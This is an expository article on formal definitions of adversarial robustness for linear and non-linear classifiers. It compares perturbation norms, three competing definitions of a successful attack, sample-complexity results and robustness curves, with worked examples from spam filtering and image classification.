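# Definitions of adversarial robustness for linear and non-linear classifiers

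## What does it mean for a classifier to withstand small changes to its input?

A classifier is adversarially robust if its answers stay correct when someone deliberately makes small changes to its inputs. A classifier is any rule that sorts inputs into classes, such as emails into "spam" or "legitimate", or photographs into a thousand kinds of object. Many classifiers that do very well on ordinary inputs do badly on deliberately changed ones. Researchers have studied this problem in spam filters since 2004 and in deep neural networks since 2013. Much of their work uses one short formal definition, which specifies what counts as a small change and what counts as a failure. Both could be defined differently, and the choice sometimes changes whether a classifier counts as robust.

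### Inputs, scores and errors

A classifier's input is a list of numbers, a vector x = (x₁, …, xₙ). A grey-scale image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 28 × 28 pixels, so it becomes a vector of 784 brightness values, usually on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). An email can become a vector with one entry per dictionary word, equal to 1 if the word occurs in the email and 0 if it does not.

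A two-class classifier computes a single number from its input x, the score f(x), and outputs +1 or −1 according to the score's sign. The inputs where f(x) = 0 form the decision boundary. The simplest score is linear, f(x) = w·x + b, which multiplies each coordinate by a weight and sums the results with a constant b. Its decision boundary is flat, which means a line in two dimensions, a plane in three and a hyperplane in more. For example, if f(x) = x₁ − x₂ + 0.5, the input (0.2, 0.9) has the score −0.2, so the classifier outputs −1. A neural network also computes a score, but its boundary can bend. A classifier with more than two classes computes one score per class and outputs the class with the highest score.

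The usual way to judge a classifier assumes that inputs and their labels come from some fixed probability distribution. The error is then the probability of a wrong answer on a fresh input X with label Y:

R(f) = P[sign f(X) ≠ Y].

Counting mistakes on a test set estimates how often a classifier is wrong on inputs drawn from the data distribution. A classifier with an error of 1% could still behave in any way on inputs that the distribution almost never produces, and an adversary can choose exactly those inputs.

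### The size of a change

Write the changed input as x' = x + δ, where δ lists the change in each coordinate. Four measures of the size of δ are in common use:

- ℓ0, the number of coordinates that change;
- ℓ1, the sum of the absolute changes, |δ₁| + … + |δₙ|;
- ℓ2, the straight-line length, √(δ₁² + … + δₙ²);
- ℓ∞, the largest absolute change in any one coordinate.

The change δ = (0.3, −0.4) has size 2 in ℓ0, 0.7 in ℓ1, 0.5 in ℓ2 and 0.4 in ℓ∞. The last three are norms in the ℓp family, given by the formula (Σ|δᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p), with ℓ∞ as the limit as p grows. ℓ0 is usually called a norm too, but it is not strictly one, since doubling δ leaves its ℓ0 size unchanged. Each norm has a dual norm, which converts a limit on the size of the change into a limit on how far a linear score can move.

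The norm ball of radius ε around x is the set of all inputs x' with ‖x' − x‖ ≤ ε. In two dimensions the ℓ1 ball is a diamond, the ℓ2 ball a disc and the ℓ∞ ball a square. With ε = 0.45, the change (0.3, −0.4) stays inside the square but leaves both the disc and the diamond. In two dimensions the measures at least stay close together. On a digit image with 784 pixels they do not:

| Change to the image | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
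|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every pixel changes by 0.1 | 784 | 78.4 | 2.80 | 0.1 |
| Eight pixels go from black to white | 8 | 8 | 2.83 | 1 |

The faint overall change is ten times smaller than the eight white dots under ℓ∞, almost ten times larger under ℓ1, and nearly the same size under ℓ2.

### Three informal ideas of robustness

Used loosely, "robust" can describe a classifier whose answer does not change when the input changes in a way nobody could see (invisibility), one whose answer does not change when the input changes only a little by some stated measure (smallness), or one that stays correct whatever an adversary does (security). These ideas entered the subject from different places, and security came first.

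Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, described spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer, in which each change to a message has a cost to the spammer. They worked out the lowest-cost set of changes that gets a given message through. The spammer makes those changes only if the gain exceeds the cost. Their filter was naive Bayes, which adds up a weight for each word and is therefore a linear classifier. It missed 94 of the 481 spam messages in one collection, and all 481 when the spammer could add up to 20 words to each message. A filter that took the spammer's best strategy into account missed 93, though this result assumes that each side knows the other's costs.

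Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, dropped the assumption that the spammer knows the filter. Their spammer can only send test messages and see which ones the filter blocks. They measured a disguise by the weighted sum of its absolute changes from the spammer's ideal message, in effect a weighted ℓ1 norm. Against two linear filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages, the median disguise needed between 10 and 34 word changes, depending on the filter and the spammer's word list. The attack never got started in 16% of runs against one filter and 28% against the other. The added words could be plainly visible, but the spammer's changes were limited because the message still had to sell something.

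*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first appeared in 2013) replaced the penalty on changes with a limit on distance. The attacker may move an input at most a distance d_max from its starting point, and within that limit pushes the score as far as possible towards the harmless class. Earlier evasion methods covered only linear classifiers and some others with a convex structure. Biggio and colleagues used gradient descent, which repeatedly steps in the direction that lowers the score fastest, so they could attack any classifier with a differentiable score. One target was a detector of malicious PDF files that counted keywords. An attacker can easily add keywords to a PDF but can hardly remove any without breaking the file, so the attack only added them. Adding five to ten keywords was enough to get past a linear detector almost every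 time.

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced changes too small to see and coined the term "adversarial example". Given an image x and a wrong label l, Szegedy and colleagues looked for the change r with the smallest ℓ2 size that makes the network classify x + r as l while keeping every pixel within its legal range. Solving this exactly is hard for a neural network, so they used an approximate search. They altered photographs that AlexNet, then a leading image classifier, had classified correctly, so that it labelled them "ostrich". The average change was about 0.0065 on a 0-to-1 scale, less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. They expected a good network to withstand such changes because a change that small cannot turn one object into another.

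An invisible change is not the same as a change with a small norm, though many papers move from one to the other without comment. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) first describes two pictures that look identical to the human eye and then restates this, "mathematically speaking", as a very small ‖x − x̃‖. But eight white dots on a black background are easy to see, while a change of the same ℓ2 size spread over the whole image may go unnoticed. Conversely, shifting a pattern of one-pixel black and white stripes sideways by one pixel changes every pixel by the maximum amount, yet hardly anyone would see a difference.

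Security comes apart from both. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) reports a search for a real product or service whose attackers would have to keep their changes indistinguishable from the original. The search found no compelling case. An attacker may well prefer a change that is hard to notice, since it is easier to deny and may work for longer, but one who cannot manage it can use a cruder change or start from a different input. *SoK* (2024), a survey of attacks, lists five situations, from strict to loose:

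- the change must be indistinguishable;
- it must preserve the content of the original;
- the input, whatever its origin, must not look suspicious;
- the input must carry some required content, as a spam message must;
- there is no constraint.

Of these tests, the one that allows only invisible changes restricts the attacker most, so it is the easiest for a classifier to pass. Failing it is still informative, because an attacker with more freedom can do at least as much damage.

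### Deliberate changes, random noise and tampered training data

All three ideas concern the worst available change rather than a typical one. Szegedy and colleagues measured both on MNIST digits. For a small network with two hidden layers, deliberate changes with a root-mean-square size of 0.058 per pixel reduced accuracy on the training images to 0%. Random Gaussian noise of size 0.1, nearly twice as large, caused no errors, and noise of size 0.3 caused 5%. Even with noise of size 1, which left the digits hardly readable, the network still classified about half the images correctly. For a linear classifier, deliberate changes of size 0.062 made it misclassify every image, while noise of size 0.3 caused errors on only 15.6%. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) points out that many readers took these findings for a flaw of deep networks, although linear classifiers have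 it too.

A classifier can be robust to noise but not to adversarial changes, because robustness to noise requires only that a randomly drawn δ seldom causes an error, while adversarial robustness requires that no allowed δ causes one. Harmful changes can be so rare among all changes of a given size that random sampling almost never finds them, but an optimizer that follows the score will still find them. Good results under noise are therefore weak evidence of adversarial robustness.

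Attacks also differ in when they happen. *Wild Patterns* (2017) defines an evasion attack as one that manipulates the input to a trained classifier. In a poisoning attack, someone tampers with the training data instead, for example to plant a backdoor, which is a hidden rule that makes the classifier misbehave whenever a chosen trigger appears in the input. Protection against one type of attack does not necessarily help against the other. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a classifier that has learned to resist small changes around each input but still has an undetected backdoor from its training data. The formal definition of adversarial robustness covers only evasion.

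### The standard definition

The usual formal statement takes smallness as its basis. A classifier is robust at an input x with label y, for a given norm and radius ε, if

sign f(x') = y for every x' with ‖x' − x‖ ≤ ε.

Zhao defines an adversarial example as any x' in the ball for which the classifier gives a different answer. To be robust, the classifier must also be right on the unchanged input, since x lies in its own ball.

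The earlier score f(x) = x₁ − x₂ + 0.5 is −0.2 at the input (0.2, 0.9), so the classifier answers −1. Suppose this answer is correct and changes to the input are limited to ε = 0.5 in the ℓ2 norm. The change (0.3, −0.4) has a norm of exactly 0.5, so it is allowed. It moves the input to (0.5, 0.5), where the score is +0.5 and the answer is +1, so the classifier is not robust at the original input. If the limit is 0.5 in the ℓ1 norm instead, that change is too large because its norm is 0.7. The classifier is still not robust, because the change (0.3, 0) is allowed and raises the score to +0.1.

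A single misclassified point within the allowed range of changes refutes a claim of robustness, but failing to find one doesn't prove the claim, because a proof must cover infinitely many points. In Biggio and colleagues' PDF experiments, neural networks at first seemed much harder to evade than linear detectors. But the networks' score was almost flat far from the boundary, which caused the gradient descent search to stop. The attack succeeded far more often when they added a term that pulled the search towards typical harmless files.

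The formula involves three choices, and the most visible is the set of allowed changes. This set is part of what security researchers call a threat model, which *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) divides into assumptions about the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The paper argues that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivially easy to refute. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, adds that success rates measured under different threat models cannot be compared directly. The formal definition needs only the adversary's capabilities, meaning the changes the adversary may make. It covers every point in the ball, so a classifier that satisfies it is safe within the ball however much the attacker knows. The ball is a convention that lets two laboratories test exactly the same claim. Zhao calls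 it a threat model and "not a complete theory of perceptual similarity". A plain ball would be the wrong set for the PDF detector, because almost every direction in it lowers the count of at least one of the roughly 100 keywords, and an attacker can hardly delete any.

The formula also applies to only a single input, whereas people usually want to know how robust the classifier is overall. They usually average over the data distribution, which gives the robust error, the probability that the classifier's answer for a newly drawn input differs from the input's label under some allowed change. The robust error is never lower than the ordinary error, because leaving the input unchanged is always allowed. A much stronger alternative is to require robustness at every possible input.

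The definition's least visible choice is to compare the classifier's answer on every x' in the ball with y, the label of the original x. One could instead compare it with the classifier's own answer on x, or with the correct label of x' itself. Gourdeau (2023), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks*, notes that the definitions in use are in some respects contradictory. Using y seems harmless while nothing in the ball changes its true class, since y is then correct everywhere, but a larger change can make the true class unclear. For example, Biggio and colleagues attacked a linear classifier of handwritten digits with a budget large enough to turn about twenty pixels from black to white. In one version of the attack, a "3" ended up looking like a mixture of a 3 and a 7. Under the standard definition, a classifier that answers "7" to that image has failed, even if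 people would also read it as a 7.

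## Which label should the answer on the changed input be compared with?

One can compare the classifier's answer on a changed input with the original input's true label, the classifier's answer on the original input, or the changed input's own true label. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found all three comparisons in the literature and grouped existing definitions by which one they use. Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019), in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, add that papers often leave the choice implicit.

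### Three definitions

Write h(x) for the classifier's answer on an input x, and c(x) for the oracle label, which is the correct label of any input, changed or not. An attack that turns x into x' succeeds

- under the prediction-change definition, if h(x') ≠ h(x);
- under the corrupted-instance definition, if h(x') ≠ c(x);
- under the error-region definition, if h(x') ≠ c(x').

The standard definition, also called the corrupted-instance definition, requires the classifier to output the original label y everywhere in the ball. Gourdeau calls it constant-in-the-ball because the answer must stay constant there. The error-region definition requires the answer to match the truth at every point in the ball, so Gourdeau calls it exact-in-the-ball. The error region is the set of inputs on which h and c disagree.

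Diochnos and colleagues turn each definition into two numbers. The risk at radius r is the probability that a fresh input X has a successful attack within distance r. The expected distance is the average size of the smallest successful change. With d(X, x') for the size of the change, "∃" for "there exists" and "inf" for the smallest value (or the limit, if there is no smallest), they are:

| Definition | Risk at radius r | Expected distance |
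|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | P[∃x': d(X, x') ≤ r and h(x') ≠ h(X)] | E[inf{d(X, x'): h(x') ≠ h(X)}] |
| Corrupted instance | P[∃x': d(X, x') ≤ r and h(x') ≠ c(X)] | E[inf{d(X, x'): h(x') ≠ c(X)}] |
| Error region | P[∃x': d(X, x') ≤ r and h(x') ≠ c(x')] | E[inf{d(X, x'): h(x') ≠ c(x')}] |

A robust classifier has low risk and a large expected distance. This distance is infinite if no change of any size succeeds. When r = 0, the prediction-change risk is zero for every classifier, and the other two risks equal the ordinary error.

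### When the definitions agree

Suppose the classifier is right on x, and the true label is the same everywhere in the ball around x. Then h(x) = c(x) = c(x') for every x' in the ball. All three definitions compare h(x') with the same label, so the same changes succeed under each. If this holds for every input, the three risks at that radius are equal.

The proof uses the two assumptions separately. Correctness on x makes the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions agree, and a constant true label makes the corrupted-instance and error-region definitions agree. This limits the damage when an assumption fails on only some inputs. Let μ be the classifier's ordinary error and β(r) the share of inputs that have an input of another true class within distance r. Then

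|Risk_PC(r) − Risk_CI(r)| ≤ μ and |Risk_CI(r) − Risk_ER(r)| ≤ β(r),

where the subscripts stand for the initials of the three definitions. With μ = 2% and β(r) = 1%, all three risks lie within three percentage points of each other. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, accordingly treat the definitions as nearly equivalent for accurate classifiers and small changes. "Small" here has to mean that β(r) is small, which depends on the task as well as on r.

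The corrupted-instance risk is never below the prediction-change risk. If h(x') ≠ h(x), the two answers cannot both equal c(x), and both x and x' lie in the ball. In the other direction, a corrupted-instance failure requires either an error on x itself or a change of answer somewhere in the ball, so

Risk_PC(r) ≤ Risk_CI(r) ≤ Risk_PC(r) + μ.

*Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals* (Lange and Vasilyan, 2025) uses the upper bound to split robust learning into two goals, making few errors and having few inputs close to the classifier's own boundary.

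The prediction-change definition gives odd results when the classifier already misclassifies the original input x. Wang and colleagues point out that a network that always gives the same wrong answer is perfectly robust under it. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) describes a misclassified input with a correctly classified neighbour, and asks whether the original should then count as the "adversarial" point. Under the prediction-change definition, moving to that neighbour is a successful attack, even though it corrects an error.

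The true label varies within the ball when the ball crosses the true boundary between classes. Gourdeau notes that classes such as "boat" and "dog" are far apart in CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, but that some handwritten digits in MNIST need only a few extra strokes to become an 8.

With two classes, the main cases look like this:

| What happens between x and x' | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region |
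|---|---|---|---|
| Right on x; class stays the same; answer flips | success | success | success |
| Right on x; class changes; answer changes with it | success | success | no success |
| Right on x; class changes; answer stays the same | no success | no success | success |
| Wrong on x; class and answer stay the same | no success | success | success |
| Wrong on x; class stays the same; answer becomes right | success | no success | no success |

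The verdicts apply only to x'. In the last case, x still adds to the corrupted-instance and error-region risks, because the classifier is wrong at x and the ball contains x.

### Rules of the form "all these bits are 1"

The definitions can disagree even for very simple classifiers. Diochnos and colleagues studied inputs made of n random bits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and measured a change by the number of bits it flips. Their classifiers, called monotone conjunctions, output "yes" if every bit on a given list is 1 and "no" otherwise. Such a classifier is linear because, for a list of k bits, the score x₁ + … + x_k − k + 0.5 is positive only when all k bits are 1.

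Suppose the true rule uses 2 bits and the learned rule uses those 2 and 18 others. To turn the learned rule's "no" into a "yes", an attacker must set every 0 among its 20 bits to 1, and a random input has 10 such zeros on average. If all 20 bits are already 1, which has probability 2⁻²⁰, a single flip changes the answer. The prediction-change distance is therefore 20/2 + 2⁻²⁰, or almost exactly 10 flips.

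Reaching the error region is much easier. The two rules disagree when the 2 true bits are 1 and at least one of the other 18 is 0. The attacker sets the 2 true bits to 1, which takes at most two flips, and flips one more bit only if the other 18 are all 1. Three flips are always enough, and the average is slightly more than one.

The learned rule is also wrong on a quarter of all inputs, so one might blame the gap on its poor accuracy. But the gap remains when the learned rule is almost perfect. If the true rule uses 20 bits and the learned rule uses all 100 available bits, they disagree on about one input in a million. The average distances in flips are:

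| True rule | Learned rule | Ordinary error | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | the same 2 bits | 0 | 1.25 | 1.25 | infinite |
| 2 bits | those 2 and 18 more | 25% | 10 | 7.75 | 1 |
| 20 bits | those 20 and 80 more | 0.0001% | 50 | 50 | 10 |

A learned rule that equals the truth has an infinite error-region distance, since no change to the input can make it wrong. Its prediction-change distance is only 1.25 flips, an eighth of the distance for the rule that is wrong on a quarter of inputs. Ranking the two rules by prediction change would therefore favor the less accurate one.

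In the 100-bit case, the classifier is right on nearly every original input, so the disagreement comes from the other assumption. An attacker who sets about ten zeros to 1 changes the true label from "no" to "yes", but the learned rule still outputs "no". The prediction change and corrupted instance definitions both count this unchanged answer as robustness.

A standard learning algorithm, FIND-S, produces this situation. It starts with all 100 bits on its list and drops any bit that is 0 in a "yes" example. When Diochnos and colleagues ran it with a true rule of 20 or more bits, the 7,232 training examples almost never included a "yes", so it kept the full list. Over 500 runs for each of 30 lengths of the true rule, the prediction-change and corrupted-instance distances were about 50 flips for true rules of 20 to 99 bits, and the error-region distance was about half the length of the true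 rule. With another algorithm, whose learned rules are never longer than the true rule, the three distances were much closer together, except where it found the true rule exactly.

### Counting only changes that keep the true label

Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, proposed a stricter definition. They start from a reference classifier, such as human vision, which plays the part of c. A change from x to x' of size at most ε is adversarial only if

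h(x) = c(x), c(x') = c(x) and h(x') ≠ c(x).

Only one case in the table meets all three conditions: the classifier gets the original input right, then changes its answer even though the input's class has not changed. Suggala and colleagues treat a mistake on the original input as an ordinary classification error. Their adversarial risk is the share of inputs for which some change meets all three conditions, so it measures the errors that the attacker adds.

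The definition removes an apparent conflict between accuracy and robustness. Suppose two inputs lie within ε of each other and have different true labels. A classifier that is right on both must change its answer between them, and the corrupted-instance definition penalizes it for doing so. Under the stricter definition the true rule has an adversarial risk of zero, because its answer never changes unless the label does. It therefore minimizes both parts of the objective

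ordinary error + λ · adversarial risk

for every weight λ ≥ 0, provided that the reference classifier has the lowest achievable error. Suggala and colleagues conclude that accuracy and robustness do not trade off. Their theorem assumes that training can pick any function at all, so it does not guarantee that a particular kind of network can achieve both.

With the corrupted-instance risk in the objective, the same conclusion holds only if there is a margin, meaning that almost no input lies within ε of a true boundary. If no lowest-error rule has such a margin, then for a large enough λ the best solution is less accurate than a lowest-error rule. Suggala and colleagues illustrated this with data from two squares separated by a gap of width 2, with 30% of the labels in each square flipped. They trained linear classifiers on 100,000 examples and measured changes in the ℓ∞ norm. Up to ε = 1,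 the error stayed at 30%, the lowest possible. For larger ε, the ε-balls around some points in each square cross the middle of the gap, and the error could rise above 30%.

When the definition excludes ordinary mistakes and changes of class, a classifier can do badly on both and still have a low adversarial risk. For example, the learned rule with 18 unnecessary bits is wrong on a quarter of inputs and misses almost every change from "no" to "yes". Its adversarial risk is still only about one in a million, because it can fail in the strict sense only on inputs where all 20 bits are 1. A rule that always answers "no" has an adversarial risk of zero. Adversarial risk is therefore informative only together with the ordinary error, and even the two together do not show whether the classifier follows real changes of class. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*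 (2025) still requires the true label to stay the same but does not require the classifier to be right on the original input, so a misclassified input counts as attacked at distance zero.

### How much data robust learning needs

Learning theorists study how many labelled examples an algorithm needs to find, with high probability, a rule with a small error. In the usual setting, this guarantee must hold for any distribution of inputs. The number of examples needed depends on the VC dimension of the class of rules, which is the largest number of inputs that rules in the class can label in every possible way. In robust learning, the definition of robustness determines whether such a guarantee is possible.

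Under the corrupted-instance definition, robust learning needs no more examples than ordinary learning, up to a constant factor. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, proved this for every class of finite VC dimension and every set of allowed changes that the learner knows. If some rule in the class has zero robust error, a sample of order (D + log(1/q))/e is enough, where D is the VC dimension, e the target error and q the allowed probability of failure. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, independently obtained the same rate for this case slightly earlier. The best previous bound grew exponentially with D.

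Both methods train many rules on random parts of the data and combine their predictions by vote. Each rule fits every allowed change of the examples it was trained on, so it can fail near a training example only if its part of the data left that example out. The vote is necessary because, for some classes, no algorithm that outputs a single rule from the class can learn robustly. Montasser proved that, for some classes, an algorithm that relies on such a training routine must run it a number of times that grows exponentially with D.

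These guarantees use the original label throughout the ball and compare the learned rule with the best rule in the class by that measure, which may not be the true rule. For example, if the true rule is a conjunction of 2 bits and an attacker can flip one bit, three quarters of all inputs are within one flip of the other class. The true rule therefore has a corrupted-instance risk of 75%, while a rule that always answers "no" has a risk of 25%. Gourdeau proves that "always no" has a lower risk than the true rule for every monotone conjunction on uniformly random bits. For parity rules, which answer according to whether the number of 1s in a fixed set of bits is odd or even, the true rule has a risk of 100% and a constant answer has a risk of 50%.

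The error-region definition avoids this problem, because the true rule always has zero risk. But Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, proved that under this definition, learning for arbitrary distributions is impossible against an attacker who can flip a single bit. Suppose the first two bits are equal in every input that the distribution produces, and the true label is either the first bit or the second. No amount of data reveals which. Once the attacker flips one of the two bits, the two possible rules disagree, so any answer is wrong under one of them. Any learned rule therefore has a risk of at least 50% for one of the two. The general theorem holds for all classes except trivial ones, which contain either a single rule or two rules that disagree on every input.

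Assuming a well-behaved distribution helps up to a point. On n uniformly random bits, Gourdeau and colleagues showed that an algorithm can learn monotone conjunctions from a sample of polynomial size if the attacker flips at most on the order of log n bits, but that no sample of polynomial size is enough if the number of flips grows faster than log n. The base-2 logarithm of a thousand is about 10, and that of a million is about 20. Gourdeau's later thesis shows that, for any κ below 2 and large enough n, the sample must contain at least 2^(κρ) examples when the attacker can flip ρ bits. With κ close to 2, each further flip multiplies this bound by almost four.

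The proof uses two conjunctions, each of 2ρ bits, that have no bits in common. Random inputs almost never satisfy either one, so the training labels are all "no" and do not distinguish the two. Yet for a large share of inputs, flipping ρ bits is enough to reach an input where they disagree. Conjunctions are linear rules, so the bound also covers linear classifiers on bits.

The results differ because the corrupted-instance definition gives every changed input its original label, while under the error-region definition the learner has to know the truth at points where it may have no data. Gourdeau also studied learners that can ask questions. On uniformly random bits, asking for the labels of individual points near the training examples does not remove the exponential growth for conjunctions. In a more powerful form of questioning, the learner asks whether its rule matches the truth throughout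 a ball and receives a counterexample if it does not. For many classes, this makes learning possible for any distribution when the ball is as large as the attacker's, but not when it is smaller.

Theorems that adversarial examples are unavoidable also depend on the definition. Using the error-region definition, Diochnos and colleagues showed that for any classifier with a 1% error on 10,000 uniformly random bits, an attacker who may flip about 117 bits can raise the error to 50%. This result doesn't apply to a perfect classifier, because it has no error region. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues describe a theorem by Shafahi and co-authors that uses prediction change and covers even perfect classifiers, if each class is spread widely enough over the input space. But when a perfect classifier changes its answer, the true class has changed too. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also measured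 real image classes and found that they occupy much smaller regions than such theorems usually assume.

### Which definition can be measured

Testing for prediction change requires no labels, so it works on any input. A corrupted-instance test requires one label per original input, which ordinary test sets provide. The error-region definition requires the correct label of every changed input, and a ball in a space of real numbers contains infinitely many inputs. Wang and colleagues call this definition "typically not measurable" and use the corrupted-instance definition instead. *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (Liu, 2026) presents all three definitions, then uses prediction change and corrupted instance for much the same reason. Liu also warns that confusing the definitions has led to published claims that only seem to contradict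 each other. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) still uses the corrupted-instance definition, counting an attack as successful when the answer on x' differs from the ground-truth label of x.

The risk can be hard to compute even with the labels. Gourdeau and colleagues note that, for real-valued inputs, one cannot in general find either the corrupted-instance or the error-region risk by checking every point.

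Diochnos and colleagues recommend keeping the definition of robustness separate from the method of estimating it. They define robustness by the error region and accept the other two definitions as approximations when the true labels of changed inputs are unavailable. This is the most defensible position, because users want a classifier to be right on the input it actually receives. Corrupted instance is the better approximation for a single overall figure, since a classifier cannot score well on it by being consistently wrong. The corrupted-instance risk differs from the error-region risk by at most β(r), the share of inputs with a real change of class nearby. It is too high if the classifier's predictions change with the true class and too low if they don't.

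The error-region definition also assumes that every changed input has a correct label. People may disagree or be unsure about an image halfway between a 3 and a 7, in which case c(x') has no agreed value. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* partly addresses this by excluding changes that take an input outside the domain on which the classifier has to answer, but someone must then decide where that domain ends.

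## Is robustness a property of one input, of a data distribution or of the whole classifier?

The definitions so far describe what happens around one input, but a claim about a classifier has to cover many inputs. An average of robustness over the data distribution always exists. A stricter definition requires the classifier's output to stay the same within a fixed radius of every input. No classifier that outputs more than one label can meet this requirement across a continuous input space, so a workable version needs an exception for inputs near the decision boundary.

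A draft ISO/IEC standard calls robustness local if it concerns specific regions of the input space and global if it concerns the whole space. Wang, Ai and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition*, report this wording but find no agreed definition of global robustness.

### One input: the robust radius

Under the prediction-change definition, a classifier h is locally robust at x, for a given norm and radius ε, if h(x') = h(x) for every x' with ‖x' − x‖ ≤ ε. If h(x) is also correct, x meets the standard definition too. The robust radius ρ(x) is the infimum of ‖x' − x‖ over all x' with h(x') ≠ h(x), so its average is the expected distance under the prediction-change definition. The classifier is locally robust at x for every ε below ρ(x) and for no ε above it.

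Izza and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, give an example with a single input feature. They trained a linear rule on five labelled numbers, and it learned to answer 1 if 0.93199x − 0.64736 ≥ 0 and 0 otherwise. Its decision boundary is the point 0.64736/0.93199 ≈ 0.6946. With one feature, the robust radius is the distance to that point:

| Training point | Class | Robust radius |
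|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6946 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.3946 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.2946 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.0054 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.3054 |

The rule classifies all five points correctly, but a change of about 0.005 is enough to alter its answer at 0.7.

### Many inputs: robust error as a curve

For a whole distribution, the robust error R_ε(h) is the corrupted-instance risk at radius ε. If the five training points are equally likely, the one-feature rule has a robust error of 0% at ε = 0.005, 20% at 0.1, 60% at 0.35 and 100% at 0.7. Its average robust radius, E[ρ(X)], is 0.339.

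Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, call any single choice of ε somewhat arbitrary and propose plotting R_ε(h) against ε. They call the result the robustness curve. Their margin curve M(ε) does the same for the prediction-change risk. Neither curve ever falls. The average robust radius is the area between the margin curve and 100%:

E[ρ(X)] = ∫₀^∞ (1 − M(ε)) dε.

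Very different curves can enclose the same area. Suppose two classifiers classify every unperturbed input correctly. One has a robust radius of 0.1 at every input, and the other has 0.02 at half of them and 0.18 at the rest, so both average 0.1. At ε = 0.05 their robust errors are 0% and 50%, and at ε = 0.15 they are 100% and 50%.

Göpfert and colleagues draw curves for a data distribution from earlier work in which one feature is a fairly reliable guide to the class and many others are weak guides. The strong feature equals the label, +1 or −1, with probability p. Each weak feature is the label times a small number η, plus random noise of variance 1. One linear rule uses only the strong feature, and another averages all the weak ones. An attacker who may change every feature by ε can shift that average by ε. With p = 95%, η = 0.1 and 900 weak features, the robust errors in the ℓ∞ norm are:

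| ε | Average of weak features | Strong feature only |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 5% |
| 0.045 | 5% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 50% | 5% |
| 0.2 | 99.9% | 5% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |

The averaging rule is better up to about ε = 0.045 and much worse above that until ε approaches 1. If a paper reports only one radius, either rule could rank higher, depending on the radius.

### Plain mistakes and inputs too near the boundary

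Chowdhury and Urner (2021), in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, divide the robust error between the error region and the margin area, which contains the inputs with a different answer somewhere in the ball. The two can overlap, so counting each input once gives

robust error = P[wrong on X] + P[right on X, but some x' in the ball gets a different answer].

The two parts of robust error can move in opposite directions. In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained the image network ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in several ways and attacked the results with AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks. After ordinary training, the network misclassified 5.15% of the unchanged test images, and the attacks succeeded on the other 94.85%. Adversarial training, in which the network learns from the worst change that an attack finds for each example, raised the first figure to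 16.17% and lowered the second to 37.49%. Robust error, the sum of the two, fell from 100% to about 54%. The figures for successful attacks are lower bounds, because a stronger attack might find more failures.

Chowdhury and Urner also use the split to describe the data rather than a particular classifier. Let R* be the lowest ordinary error any classifier can achieve, and let Φ(r) be the share of inputs within r of the boundary of a classifier that achieves it. The split implies that this classifier's robust error is at most R* + Φ(r). No classifier can have a robust error below R*, so this one is within Φ(r) of the best possible robust error. Conversely, the classifier with the lowest robust error has an ordinary error of at most R* + Φ(r). Training for accuracy and training for robustness therefore have nearly the same goal when few inputs lie near the most accurate classifier's boundary.

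Beyond that point, the agreement can break down abruptly. Chowdhury and Urner construct a distribution with cleanly separated classes where, at a slightly larger radius, the most accurate classifier and the most robust one disagree on half of all inputs. They therefore favour a radius that varies with the local spacing of the data.

### Why no classifier is robust everywhere

The simplest definition of global robustness requires a classifier to be locally robust at every possible input, with the same ε. On a continuous input space, only a classifier that always gives the same answer meets this definition.

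To see why, take two inputs a and b that get different answers, and bisect the line segment between them. The midpoint's answer cannot match both h(a) and h(b), so at least one half has endpoints with different answers. Keep that half and repeat. The segments shrink towards a single point z, and every ball around z, however small, contains one of them entirely. The endpoints of that segment get different answers, so at least one of those answers differs from h(z). Hence ρ(z) = 0, and the classifier is not locally robust at z for any ε > 0.

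The proof assumes only that every point on the line is a valid input, so it covers both linear classifiers and neural networks, with any number of classes. For discrete features, such as bits, one can go from a to b by changing one feature at a time, and at some step a single change alters the answer. Izza and Marques-Silva searched for such pairs of inputs in 13 neural networks with binarized internal values, trained on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and found one in every network, usually within seconds. The theorem guarantees that these pairs exist, so finding them does not show how common they are or whether they resemble real images.

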